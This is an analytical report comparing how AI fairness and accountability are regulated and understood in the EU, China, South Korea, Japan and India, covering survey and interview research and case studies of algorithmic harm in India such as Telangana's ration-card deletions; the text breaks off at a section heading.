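South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It classes loan screening and decisions about eligibility for public services as "high-impact" uses. People affected by AI should be able to obtain a clear explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. Businesses that provide high-impact AI must prepare such explanations, arrange human oversight and keep records.

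The applicant would depend on the Ministry of Science and ICT to enforce these duties. The ministry can investigate a business and order it to comply, but it cannot fine a business for explaining a decision badly unless the business ignores that order. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Older Korean laws are more useful to people affected by automated decisions. Since 2020, borrowers have been able to ask for an explanation of an automated credit assessment, submit information in their favour and request a new calculation. An amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act, in effect since March 2024, also lets people demand an explanation of any fully automated decision that significantly affects them. They can sometimes refuse the decision, but not if they consented to it or it was necessary for a contract. The amendment excludes automated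 decisions that administrative agencies make under a separate statute, so a person denied a benefit by such a decision would have to use the ordinary procedures for challenging officials.

### Japan and India

Japan's AI Promotion Act came fully into force in September 2025. It created a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, and it asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. When someone's use of AI harms people's rights, the government can investigate and offer guidance or advice. The Act sets no fines and gives individuals no right to an explanation. The government has suggested that it could publish the names of companies in serious cases. Bovens would count that as a consequence, but the applicant cannot start the process herself.

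Japan's data protection law would let her see her data and correct mistakes. This would achieve little, because the bank's figures are accurate and the law has no general equivalent of Article 22. She would have more recourse if a public agency had refused her a benefit. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give reasons for refusing an application, and she could then appeal or sue.

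India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, recommend relying on existing laws and voluntary measures for now. One of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint". The guidelines also recommend that companies provide channels for complaints and that liability depend on a company's role and the risk involved, but they create no enforceable right.

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is binding, but most of its duties take effect only in May 2027 under the government's published timetable. A bank will then have to ensure that data are accurate and complete if it is likely to use them to make a decision about someone. The Act contains no right to contest an automated decision. Complaints go to a Data Protection Board and then to a tribunal, and civil courts cannot hear them. Any fine goes to the government, and the victim receives no compensation.

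The applicant already has something more practical in the Reserve Bank of India's code of fair practice, which directs banks to state in writing their main reasons for rejecting a loan. If the state had refused her a benefit, she could petition a High Court or cite the Right to Information Act, which requires public authorities to give reasons to the people their decisions affect.

India has also tried to make fairness something an auditor can certify. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025), whose first author works for India's telecommunications department, describes a 2023 standard from the government's Telecommunication Engineering Centre for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. The paper identifies a real weakness in laws such as the EU's AI Act, which often require fairness without specifying how to test it. A good rating could reassure a bank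 that wants to buy a model, but a loan applicant rejected by the model would still not know why.

### Comparing the five systems

The table compares what the applicant could do about the loan.

| | Who must explain the refusal to her | What she can demand | Highest relevant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The bank, or the agency whose score decided the matter | Explanation, human review, a chance to contest | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, plus damages |
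| China | The bank | Explanation; a decision that is not purely automated | 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, plus damages |
| South Korea | The bank or credit agency | Explanation, new calculation, sometimes human review | 30 million won under the AI Basic Act |
| Japan | Nobody, under the AI or data protection laws | Access to her data and correction of errors | None under the AI law; ¥100 million for defying the data regulator |
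| India | The bank, under banking rules | Main reasons; access to her data and correction from May 2027 | None under the AI guidelines; ₹500 million for most breaches of the data law |

Regulators rarely impose these maximum penalties, but the maximums differ greatly. A large bank would hardly notice the Korean fine, worth roughly €20,000, while a fine of 4% or 5% of turnover could change its behaviour.

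Under the newest AI rules, European companies broadly answer to individuals and courts, Chinese companies to the state, and Japanese and Indian companies to industry and public opinion. This pattern comes mostly from comparing statutes with "AI" in the title, and it misdescribes the legal systems as wholes. On paper, the applicant has stronger rights against a bank in China than in Japan. South Korea combines a ministry that supervises businesses with individual rights similar to Europe's. In all five places, someone who is refused a public benefit can go to court under administrative laws that have nothing to do with AI.

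### Does culture explain the differences?

Moral culture does not explain these laws well, because societies with similar traditions can have different rules. China, South Korea and Japan share a long Confucian tradition, yet China and South Korea let people challenge automated decisions, while Japan has no such general right. Individualism does not predict the law well either. The United States, which many writers consider more individualist than Europe, has no general counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, but it has required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons since the 1970s.

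Even in Japan, which might seem the best case for a cultural explanation, people had practical reasons to avoid lawsuits. In 1963 the legal sociologist Takeyoshi Kawashima argued that Japanese people avoided them because they preferred harmony to open conflict, and a law that relies on guidance and embarrassment appears to suit such a society. The American scholar John Haley challenged this in 1978, pointing out that Japan had few judges and lawyers, and that its courts were slow and offered limited remedies. Haley's explanation is more convincing because it identifies obstacles that a government can remove. It also suggests how a legal system can produce habits that observers later attribute to culture.

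#### Regime type and industrial strategy

China's political system explains its register of algorithms better than Confucian ethics does. A government that fears people organizing without its approval has a reason to inspect algorithms that influence public opinion. But the type of government doesn't explain why Japan and India, both democracies, give the applicant fewer rights against automated decisions than China does. The Chinese government also responds to public complaints in some areas. In 2020 a magazine described how delivery apps pushed riders to take risks to meet their deadlines, and the 2022 rules on algorithms include a duty to protect such workers.

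Industrial strategy explains more of the recent legislation. Japan's government wants the country to be the easiest place in the world to develop and use AI. India's guidelines favour innovation, South Korea has suspended its fines, and the EU has delayed its rules partly to reduce costs for companies. These governments all fear falling behind, despite their different moral traditions. Strategy explains the older rights less well, since South Korea and the EU are as eager for AI investment as Japan and still let people challenge automated decisions.

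#### Inherited law

Colonial and borrowed law helps explain the remedies against officials. Indian High Courts can issue writs, a kind of court order inherited from Britain, to correct unlawful decisions by public bodies. Japan modelled much of its law on Germany's in the late nineteenth century and imposed its own legal system on Korea during colonial rule. Lawmakers in Japan and South Korea therefore started from similar legal materials, which makes it more surprising that the two countries now treat a bank's software differently.

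### The Brussels effect

South Korea and China probably resemble the EU because their legislators studied EU law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world without negotiating them. Companies may adopt EU standards everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, and foreign governments may then copy the standards into their own law. In Bradford's account, companies adopt the standards everywhere only if the EU's market is large, its regulators are capable, its rules are strict, customers cannot easily move elsewhere, and the product is hard to divide between markets.

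A bank can easily explain loan refusals to customers in Vienna without doing the same for customers in Mumbai, so companies have little reason to apply Article 22 of the GDPR outside the EU voluntarily. Governments have spread it instead. By early 2023, the Australian scholar Graham Greenleaf had counted 162 countries with data privacy laws, many of them influenced by European models.

The EU also gives countries an incentive to strengthen their data protection, since personal data can flow freely to a country once the Commission decides that its protection is adequate. But this incentive cannot explain South Korea's general right to challenge automated decisions. The Commission approved South Korea in December 2021, more than a year before the Korean legislature created that right, and had approved Japan in 2019 even though Japan had no general rule of this kind. Korean legislators appear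 to have adopted the right because they wanted it, or because the European law had made it seem like a normal part of data protection.

The causes overlap. A government may copy a European rule because its citizens demand protection, then weaken it to help local industry. Five legal systems are too few to separate these influences, but enough to show that culture alone predicts the law poorly.

#### Protection or export of priorities

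The van example illustrates the case for European-style rules. An applicant can challenge the decision if she learns that her neighbours' debts raised her risk score, but not if she hears only that she failed a check. Most of the moral traditions considered earlier would support telling her the reason. A right to speak to a person is also compatible with Ubuntu or Confucian ethics, although followers of either might want the bank to do more. Countries with few specialist lawyers can save time by adapting a text that courts have already interpreted, and China's clause on prices shows that a country borrowing rules can add its own concerns.

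Critics reply that the EU exports its priorities along with its protections. The GDPR mainly treats harm as something that happens to an identifiable person, who can then complain. If the bank's model makes it hard for anyone in a district to borrow, explaining each decision to each applicant may not help the district. Enforcing a right also costs money, so a country without a well-funded regulator may end up with European paperwork but no effective remedy. Its residents also had no vote on the original rules.

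Calling a rule an imposition underestimates legislators who chose it freely and rewrote it, as South Korea's did. The objection is stronger when a poorer country copies a law to keep its access to European data or customers. A country can also add collective rights to individual ones. Indian legislators could, for example, give the applicant a right to an explanation and let residents of her district challenge the model together.

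The AI Act may be a worse model for other countries than the GDPR. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu warn of a "Brussels side-effect", in which other countries copy the Act's product-safety approach, which protects fundamental rights less well. Most of the Act's duties concern documentation, testing and risk management, which a provider completes for a regulator or an auditor. Article 86 is one of the few provisions that an affected person can use directly. The Act sets no specific maximum fine for companies that breach it, so each member state has to decide what happens to a bank that ignores a request for an explanation.

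## What people mean by fair and accountable AI: surveys, experiments and interviews

Laws and ethics guidelines mainly record what officials think, so researchers have also asked other people what fairness and accountability require, through fixed-answer questionnaires or long interviews. With both methods, answers differ between countries, but the differences often don't match the usual contrast between an individualist West and a communal East.

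### Four countries choose among four metrics

Sasaki and colleagues asked 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States to choose among the four fairness metrics defined in the first section. A marketing company recruited the respondents to match each country's population by age and gender. Respondents read an explanation of each metric under a plain name, such as "equal probability for qualified candidates", and answered eight questions to check their understanding. They then picked the metric they considered most appropriate in each of three scenarios. In the first, a company hires men and women for sales jobs. In the second, students compete for art awards, some of whom have artist parents. In the third, a company gives awards to male and female employees for high sales.

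Only 1,533 of the 4,000 people answered at least half of the check questions correctly, and Sasaki and colleagues left everyone else out of the analysis.

| | Passed the check (of 1,000) | Most chosen metric | Chose the same metric in all three scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Equalized odds, though it depended on the scenario | 37% |
| France | 241 | Equal number | 35% |
| Japan | 496 | Equal opportunity | 40% |
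| United States | 284 | Equal opportunity | 30% |

Answers varied more by country than by any other characteristic in the survey. Men leaned slightly towards demographic parity and women towards equalized odds. Religious and non-religious people in the same country mostly gave similar answers, while people who shared a religion but lived in different countries often disagreed.

Sasaki and colleagues found that Japan was closer to the United States than France was. They had expected China to resemble Japan, and France to resemble the United States. Four countries are too few to show how East and West compare on average, but the East-West division was a poor predictor of these results.

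China may also be closer to Japan and the United States than the table suggests. Equalized odds includes equal opportunity, and earlier research found that non-experts have trouble understanding it. In the 60-job example, the two metrics gave the same split, and only the metric favoured in France would change who was hired.

### Why the French respondents differed

Sasaki and colleagues offer three explanations. French respondents may really have thought equal number was the fairest metric, they may have picked it because it was the easiest to understand, or many may have answered at random and it was chosen most often by chance.

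Random answering is the least likely explanation. If people had chosen at random among four metrics, only about 6% would have picked the same one in all three scenarios, but 35% of the French respondents did. Some of those respondents may still have clicked the same button each time without thinking.

The second explanation is harder to dismiss because so few French respondents passed the check. If every question had four possible answers, as the questions about equal number did, about one in nine people who guessed every answer would have passed. If everyone who failed was guessing, roughly 100 of the 241 French people who passed were probably guessing too. Across the four countries, people who had not finished high school also often chose equal number, which fits the idea that it appeals to people who find the other metrics confusing.

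But Americans did only slightly better on the check than the French, and they did not favour the easiest metric. The original French sample also contained more university graduates than the American or Japanese one. Difficulty may have increased the French preference for equal numbers, but it probably doesn't fully explain that preference.

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the French are used to affirmative action that balances genders and races in employment. They are wrong about race, since France forbids racial quotas, but French law requires a minimum share of each sex on large companies' boards. This requirement might make equal numbers of men and women seem normal. Affirmative action explains the art awards less well, because no French law requires a balance between artists' children and other children.

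The questionnaire may also have influenced the results. The English version of its consent form gives "the balance of how many male and female to hire" as an example of fairness, which encourages people to judge fairness by counting men and women. The English version also introduces demographic parity with the sentence that defines equal number. If respondents saw that sentence, some could not have known which of the two metrics they were choosing. The paper prints only the English version, so readers can't check whether the French, Chinese and Japanese versions had the same faults.

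In Japan, many people answered "other" for the art awards, apparently because they thought an award should not take students' parents into account. They rejected the assumption behind all four metrics, that fairness depends on comparing groups. A survey that offered only the metrics would not have recorded this objection.

### Whether "fair" can be translated

The word "fair" is hard to translate. In her 2006 book *English: Meaning and Culture*, the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued that it has no exact equivalent in other languages, even European ones. She ties the word to a modern English-speaking view of social life, in which people may pursue their own interests and compete as long as they keep to rules that everyone can accept. German speakers borrowed the word from English. French translators have to choose between words such as *juste*, closer to "just" or "correct", and *équitable*,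 closer to "equitable".

If Wierzbicka is right, people who take a survey about fairness in four languages may be answering four slightly different questions. French and American respondents could then agree about whom to hire but differ about whether the choice is "fair", because the word they are given means something slightly different in each language.

One reply is that people can have an idea without a single word for it. In 2015 Peter Blake and colleagues reported an experiment with children in seven societies. One child could accept or reject a division of sweets with another, and rejecting it left both with nothing. In all seven societies, children came to reject divisions that gave them less than the other child, so this reaction can't depend on knowing the English word. Only in Canada, the United States and Uganda did older children also reject divisions that gave them more. Wierzbicka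 could point out that English is widely used in all three countries, but three countries are too few to show that the word makes the difference.

Another reply is that English speakers don't agree on what "fair" means either. Only 30% of the Americans in Sasaki and colleagues' analysis chose the same metric in all three scenarios, and American politicians disagree about whether disparate impact is unfair. This casts doubt on Wierzbicka's strongest claim, that fairness is an idea peculiar to English speakers. But her narrower point about translation is enough to make a survey hard to interpret.

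Researchers can reduce the problem by asking about concrete results, such as whether the employer should divide its 60 jobs 30–30 or 48–12. They can also have a second translator turn each question back into the original language. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) used scenarios from everyday life in Bangladesh, including ride-sharing and beauty filters, and questioned university students in two languages. Local examples are easier to understand, but they make the answers harder to compare with those from other countries.

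Categories can be as hard to translate as words. Sasaki and colleagues used the same American list of ethnic groups for participants in the United States, China and Japan. In the Japanese sample, 59 people described themselves as white, and in the Chinese sample, 16 described themselves as Native American or Alaska Native. A few may have answered accurately, but it seems more likely that many were confused or careless.

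### Judging a bank's decisions

In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) trained a model on 1,000 real loan decisions from a financial company and showed 388 participants its decisions on 300 applications. The model approved foreigners at 72% of the rate for citizens, compared with 85% in the company's own decisions. Participants could mark a decision as fair or unfair and change how much weight the model gave to each piece of information.

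When participants explained their judgements afterwards, 26% mentioned whether the applicant could afford the loan, 16% mentioned equal opportunity, and 15% mentioned fairness to the individual. Combining everyone's suggested weights raised the approval ratio from 72% to 81%. But used individually, the weights from half of the 230 people who suggested changes would have made the ratio worse.

Nakao and colleagues studied culture using six national scores developed by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who began with data on IBM employees around the world. One score, "uncertainty avoidance", measures a society's discomfort with ambiguity. Of the decisions they chose to judge, participants from countries with high uncertainty avoidance called an average of 22% unfair, compared with 17% for other participants. Individualism, which writers on AI ethics mention far more often, made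 no significant difference to this share. But participants from less individualist countries more often said they had checked for equal opportunity or looked at sensitive characteristics such as gender (20% compared with 12%).

These results are weak evidence about the world as a whole, because 345 of the 388 participants came from Europe and only two from Asia. Nakao and colleagues also acknowledge that Hofstede's scores should not be applied to individuals, yet they sorted each participant into a "high" or "low" group by country. A Portuguese participant who gambled would therefore still be classed as someone who avoids uncertainty. In effect, the study compares two groups of mostly European countries, which also differ in wealth, banking and many other ways.

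Although Nakao and colleagues were studying how fairness varies across cultures, they used the American 80% threshold to judge whether each cultural group had made the model fair enough. By that standard, for example, participants from less "masculine" countries (less competitive ones, in Hofstede's terms) fell just short at 79%.

Small national samples are another common weakness. In *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development* (Eryilmaz, 2026), 127 people from ten European countries and Türkiye, an average of fewer than 12 per country, responded to 12 statements. Differences between countries accounted for 11% of the variation in answers to the statement on accountability, but with so few people in so many groups, chance alone would be expected to produce about 8%.

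The statement was that those responsible for AI's actions "are always reachable". It describes how things are, so a Norwegian and an Italian could answer differently while wanting the same kind of accountability.

### Dilemmas for driverless cars

The largest study, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website decided whether a driverless car with failed brakes should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups varied in nine ways, including number, age, sex, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

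Worldwide, people strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, a young character was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than an old one.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 participants by how similar their answers were. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
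- **Eastern:** Japan and Taiwan, along with mostly Muslim countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for saving the young was much weaker here.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories once under French rule. Participants here had stronger preferences for saving women, the young, the fit and people of high status.

France again differs from the United States, but so does Japan, which was close to the United States in the survey on fairness metrics. Two countries may agree on one moral question and disagree on another, so a single measure of "cultural distance" will hide these differences. The Eastern cluster also combines Confucian and Islamic traditions, which start from very different premises, as the section on philosophy showed.

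The study gives some support to the contrast between individualist and collectivist countries. People in individualist countries had a stronger preference for saving the larger group, and people in collectivist countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. But responses also varied with economic conditions and institutions. Participants from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more, and those from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. These are correlations across countries, so they can't show which factor causes the differences.

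Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their participants chose themselves. The participants had heard of the website, had internet access and were probably interested in driverless cars. Having millions of participants makes the averages very precise but does not make the sample representative. It is somewhat reassuring that the clusters resemble groupings from other surveys.

The website also forced participants to choose between the two groups. In 2020 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that most people preferred to treat the groups equally when they had that option. Its absence matters for policy because a German ethics commission had ruled in 2017 that driverless cars must not distinguish between people by age. Awad and colleagues saw a conflict between this rule and public opinion, but participants who agreed with the rule could not say so. The experiment is also weak evidence about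 fairness in more ordinary AI systems, because deciding whom a car should kill is very different from deciding whom to hire.

### Control, connection and whether the answers are comparable

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024) examines whether people want to control AI or feel connected to it. The hypothesis was that people who see themselves as separate from their surroundings want control, while those who see themselves as part of their surroundings want connection. The main study analysed answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read about one of six imaginary systems, such as an AI that manages a home, and rated the importance of control and connection from 1 to 5. They also chose between pairs of descriptions of an ideal AI.

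| | Importance of control | Importance of connection | Want AI to have feelings | Want AI that needs care from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 4.21 | 2.61 | 24% | 17% |
| African Americans | 4.08 | 3.13 | 44% | 31% |
| Chinese | 3.72 | 3.81 | 82% | 59% |

European Americans, African Americans and Chinese respondents all thought control was important. They differed more over connection, with African Americans between the other two groups. The gap between European Americans and African Americans was nearly half as large as the gap between European Americans and Chinese respondents, and a survey that reported only an American average would have hidden it.

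The Chinese respondents were on average nearly nine years younger than the European Americans and higher on their own country's income scale, and about 70% of them were men, compared with 46% of the European Americans. The groups' results still differed after adjustment for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, but other differences between the samples may have affected them.

It is also uncertain whether a 4 means the same thing in each group. Survey researchers call this the problem of measurement invariance. A questionnaire is invariant if people with the same underlying attitude tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of someone's answer is

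x = τ + λη + ε

where x is the number the person ticks, η is the strength of the attitude, and ε is random error. The slope λ shows how strongly the attitude affects the answer, and the intercept τ shifts all of a group's answers up or down. Researchers test invariance in three steps. They check first that the same questions go together in each group, then that λ is the same, and finally that τ is the same. They can compare the groups' averages with confidence only if the questionnaire passes all three.

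Suppose Chinese respondents and European Americans want control equally strongly, with an average η of 3.7 and a λ of 1 in both groups. If τ is 0 for the Chinese respondents but 0.5 for the European Americans, their survey averages will be 3.7 and 4.2. That is almost exactly the gap in the table, although the two groups have the same attitude.

This test requires more than one question per measure, and the study used only one each for control and connection. The nine choices about an ideal AI were consistent with one another across the whole sample, but that does not show that they worked the same way in each group. The paper calls for more work on whether its measures are reliable and valid.

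There is still a reason to trust the finding on connection more than the one on control. Earlier studies found that East Asian respondents choose the middle of a scale more often than Americans do, which would pull their averages towards 3. This could explain why the Chinese average for control was lower, but not why the Chinese average for connection was well above 3 when the European American average was below it. A general habit of agreeing could raise the Chinese average for connection, but it should have raised the average for control too.

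The preferences are also hypothetical, because this study did not test how people behave with real systems. Someone who likes the idea of an AI with feelings may not want one at home.

### What experts said in interviews

For *Narratives of Digital Ethics*, the largest interview project, Wendehorst, Eitenberger and colleagues (2024) worked with 11 national academies of sciences and interviewed 75 experts from around the world. Justice, dignity and privacy were important to experts everywhere. The researchers had expected people in different regions to emphasize different values, but the interviews did not support this.

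People differed in what they took the values to mean and in the stories they told about them. In one of the report's examples, some experts took freedom to mean freedom from surveillance, or being able to choose what to do with one's own data. From the perspective of Indigenous data sovereignty, freedom meant that a community could define, collect and own its data without colonial interference. Some experts also raised the problem from the van loan example, that one person's data can reveal things about family and friends.

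Wendehorst and colleagues call the recurring stories "narratives" and describe five common types. One type, "coloniality", concerns domination from outside, and another, "GDPR", is named after the EU's privacy law. People who tell different stories may still share the same values. For example, two people may both care about privacy but disagree about whether companies or governments threaten it more, which is partly a disagreement about facts.

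Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues (2025) argue in *Situated ethics*, a later article on the same project, that these local meanings should influence how people design and regulate AI. They also want to keep universal human rights, so that nobody can use cultural values to justify discrimination or the abuse of power.

*Lost in Translation*, a smaller study that examined specific principles in more detail, interviewed 14 experts in ten countries for 45 to 60 minutes each and asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy. The experts often described privacy as belonging to a family or community, and one complained that privacy laws "only recognize the individual". The experts also treated transparency as a basis for trust. One described farmers who asked how an AI system knew whether it would rain and became uncomfortable about sharing their data when nobody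 could explain.

The experts talked about fairness mostly in terms of who can use AI and who has a say in designing it. One said that a system is not fair "if people cannot even access it". Another, from Kenya, felt left behind because no chatbot responded in Swahili. Some also thought it unfair that the people who label data and moderate violent content have no protection at work. None of these concerns appears in the four fairness metrics, which apply only after people have entered the pool of applicants.

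The wording of the question may have encouraged these answers. Interviewers asked the experts to define each value "based on your cultural context", which may have led them to describe what is distinctive about their culture and leave out what it shares with others. The study included only one expert in the United States and one in France, so it cannot show how far Western experts would have answered differently.

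### Experts who speak for a public

The experts in both projects were often describing other people's views. Wendehorst and colleagues warn of an "expert voice fallacy", since scholars and activists can build a reputation by taking original or extreme positions that few others share. The researchers conducted every interview in English and recruited some participants through earlier ones, so they may have reached a small international circle. They add that young people's views are largely missing.

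Some of the experts also repeated the familiar claim that non-Western cultures are communal and Western ones individualist. They may have been right, but people who work on AI ethics have usually read the same literature about Ubuntu and Confucianism. If the experts were repeating what they had read, their agreement is little additional evidence for the claim, just as copied wording in ethics guidelines is little evidence that their authors agree.

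It can even be unclear whom an expert is speaking for. *Lost in Translation* attributes a remark about how Māori families think of privacy ("we talk about us") to a participant listed under Bangladesh. This may be a labelling error, but a reader can't tell whether the remark comes from someone in New Zealand or is an outsider's impression.

The experts whom Wendehorst and colleagues interviewed repeatedly said that no country has a single culture. Age, gender, education and income all affect what people experience as good or harmful, and software engineers in different countries may agree with one another more than with their own neighbours. Surveys also show differences within countries, but the size of those differences depends on the question. African Americans and European Americans differed over connection with AI, while Sasaki and colleagues found no large differences between Black,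 white and Hispanic Americans in the hiring scenario. Religion and gender also mattered less than country in their survey.

### Where surveys and interviews agree and clash

Both methods suggest that people in different countries disagree more about priorities than about whether fairness matters. The experts shared the same core values, and Sasaki and colleagues' respondents, on average, accepted most of the metrics as appropriate before they had to pick one. The same pattern appears in ethics guidelines, where agreement on words does not settle which policy to choose.

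The findings conflict most clearly on what should be equal. The experts in *Lost in Translation* wanted equal access and representation more than equal outcomes, while the French respondents favoured the metric that most directly equalizes outcomes. But the survey did not offer access as an answer, and the interviewers did not ask about metrics. In the hiring example, an expert might have asked whether everyone in group B had a good enough internet connection to play the computer games. A survey respondent with the same concern could express it only by answering "other".

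The two methods also differ on how much individualism explains. Experts often used it to contrast the West with everywhere else. The surveys support that contrast for people's connection with AI and for sparing the young in a crash, but not for fairness metrics, where Japan resembled the United States. In the loan study, individualism affected what people said they had looked for but not how many decisions they judged unfair. Individualism is therefore a poor basis for predicting which fairness metric a country's public would prefer.

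Accountability has received much less attention. Neither Sasaki and colleagues nor Awad and colleagues asked who should answer for a decision. *Lost in Translation* did not include accountability among its five values, although some experts raised it when discussing transparency. They wanted people to be able to question a decision and trace how it was made, which covers the first part of Bovens's definition. They said less about consequences, though the farmers who hesitated to share their data could impose one themselves by withholding it.

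Some of the experts in the larger project thought that AI's complexity would always make accountability impossible. That would follow only if the software itself had to be held accountable. A bank can explain why it chose to rely on a model it doesn't fully understand, and a court can penalize the bank for that choice.

A survey could describe the van loan and ask whether the applicant should receive an explanation, a new decision by a human, a meeting with the bank, or compensation. None of these studies did, so they can't show whether people in Japan, who have fewer legal rights against automated decisions than people in China or South Korea, also want fewer.

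## What happens when AI systems are used outside the society they were designed for

Surveys mostly ask people to judge imaginary systems, so researchers have to study real systems in use to find out what they do in a new society. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) did this for India in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*. The team, all from Google, interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts who had spent 10 to 30 years working with marginalized communities or on social justice. It also analysed news reports, policy documents and earlier research on AI systems in India.

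### Assumptions that failed in India

A fairness metric compares people using rows in a table, so it works only if each row stands for one person. Many Indian apps identify people by phone number, but women often borrow phones, and many people use several SIM cards or change numbers frequently. In door-to-door surveys, the head of the household, usually a man, often answers for the women, and the interviewer records his answers as theirs. A developer who calculates an approval rate for women from such data could get a precise figure that partly reflects their husbands' data.

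Developers also assume that their data are reasonably complete. At the time of the study, about half of Indians, mostly women, rural people and Adivasis (indigenous peoples), had no internet access. Some safety apps let users mark places as dangerous, and the apps then pass the scores to the police. Many of the experts feared that the users were mostly middle class and tended to mark slums and areas where Muslims or Dalits (the formerly untouchable castes) live, which could bring more police there. Collecting more reports from the same users would not correct this.

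American researchers often treat a postcode as a stand-in for race because segregation left many neighbourhoods racially uniform. In many Indian postcodes, slums stand next to expensive houses. Removing postcodes from a model may therefore do less to prevent discrimination in India, where a surname can reveal caste or religion. Other clues mean different things in different parts of India. One expert said a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

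The last assumption is that exposing a harm can lead to its correction. In the United States, researchers tested face recognition products, journalists publicized the errors, and some companies and cities stopped using the technology. Several of the Indian experts said they could not get the data, the software or even the results. A journalist among them said the Indian technology press mostly covered business: "We don't ask tough questions of the state or tech companies." Others said Indian users had almost no way to get mistakes corrected, and that companies sometimes failed to recognize a problem until an activist contacted their staff directly.

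### Lending apps and film stars

Many Indians have no credit history, so lending apps assess them using data from their phones. Sambasivan and colleagues cite a report that popular apps treated calling their parents daily, storing more than 58 contacts and playing car-racing games as signs that applicants had good credit. Many of the experts they interviewed concluded that the developers had imagined a middle-class man as the user, although studies of small loans show that women repay them at high rates. One expert found that women borrowed in the names of male relatives to avoid the bias they expected.

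This workaround would also distort an audit. When a woman repays a loan in her brother's name, the lender records the repayment as a man's. A developer who checked equal opportunity between men and women would use data that leave out many of the women who repaid.

In another case, police stations in eight Indian states used a face recognition service built from a Western model. Its makers recognized that the model might not suit India, so they retrained it on photographs of Indian film stars to reduce its bias. But these stars are overwhelmingly fair-skinned, conventionally attractive and able-bodied, unlike most of the people the police would scan. Sambasivan and colleagues give no error rates, so it is unclear whether the retraining helped.

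### What the study recommends and how far to trust it

Sambasivan and colleagues argue that adapting a model's outputs to India could be "window dressing" if its makers remain distant from the people it affects. They want researchers to test for bias by caste, religion and other categories relevant to India, and to let communities help decide what a system is for. They also want to support the journalists, advocacy groups and judges who could hold the system's makers to account.

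Their most precise technical suggestion concerns university admissions in India, where authorities assign students to hundreds of courses at once, using test scores, students' preferences and reservation quotas. The usual fairness metrics assume a single choice from one pool of applicants. Economists already study how to match people to places under such constraints, so fairness researchers could borrow their methods. The other proposals form a research agenda that nobody had yet tested.

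The evidence has limits. The team interviewed 36 experts, 25 of them men, but none of the borrowers and welfare claimants they spoke for. All the interviews were in English, which by the paper's own figure only 10% of Indians understand. The accounts of particular systems come largely from news reports and other secondary sources, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The paper also has no Western comparison group, and it contrasts India's difficulties with some of the West's successes, which probably exaggerates the difference.

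### Food cards in Telangana

The southern Indian state of Telangana provides subsidized food to households with ration cards. To decide who is eligible, it has used Samagra Vedika, software that combines government records into a profile of each resident. *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in Telangana* (Tapasya, Sambhav and Joshi, 2024) found that many profiles were wrong and that the state knew this but did not fix them.

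One error affected Bismillah Bee, whose late husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The software confused him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, and officials accepted the match, according to the Pulitzer Center, which supported the investigation. Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The government at first claimed all of these people were fraudulent, but the investigation found that the state had wrongly excluded several thousand.

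The larger figures include more than software errors. Some households were ineligible, and the technology may not account for the earliest deletions, since South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) dates its use for deletions from 2016. However, "several thousand" is probably a minimum, because a wrongful exclusion is discovered only if someone rechecks the case.

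The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations, but the Telangana High Court refused to hear the case. According to The News Minute, the Supreme Court told the state that it should have been more cautious. Deccan Herald quotes the order, which directed officials to verify all the cancelled cards in the field and to deal quickly with complaints. The order came in April 2022, up to eight years after the cancellations.

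Bee and at least four other women also went to the High Court. According to The Reporters' Collective, the court found in November 2023 that two of the petitioners were entitled to food, but they still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. In January 2024 the state invited applications for new cards and used the same software to assess the applications.

Telangana has since expanded the programme. Deccan Chronicle's *Ration Card e-KYC Mandatory by July 31; No Deadline Extension Yet* (2026) puts the total at 10.5 million cards covering 34 million people, who had to complete an electronic identity check by the end of July. Hindustan Times' *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families* (2026) reports that the state launched cards with QR codes in August. It is unclear whether Samagra Vedika is still used to help decide who gets a card, or how many wrongly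 excluded families are receiving rations again.

Other states have been deleting cards too. Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* reports that 24.9 million have been deleted nationally since 2020. In November 2026 the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy reported that the central government was preparing to remove ineligible recipients nationwide. The government's food department had found that some recipients owned cars or air conditioners or had government jobs. Removing them may be justified, but the software wrongly identified Bee's family as car owners.

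### Foreign ideas, bad records and weak institutions

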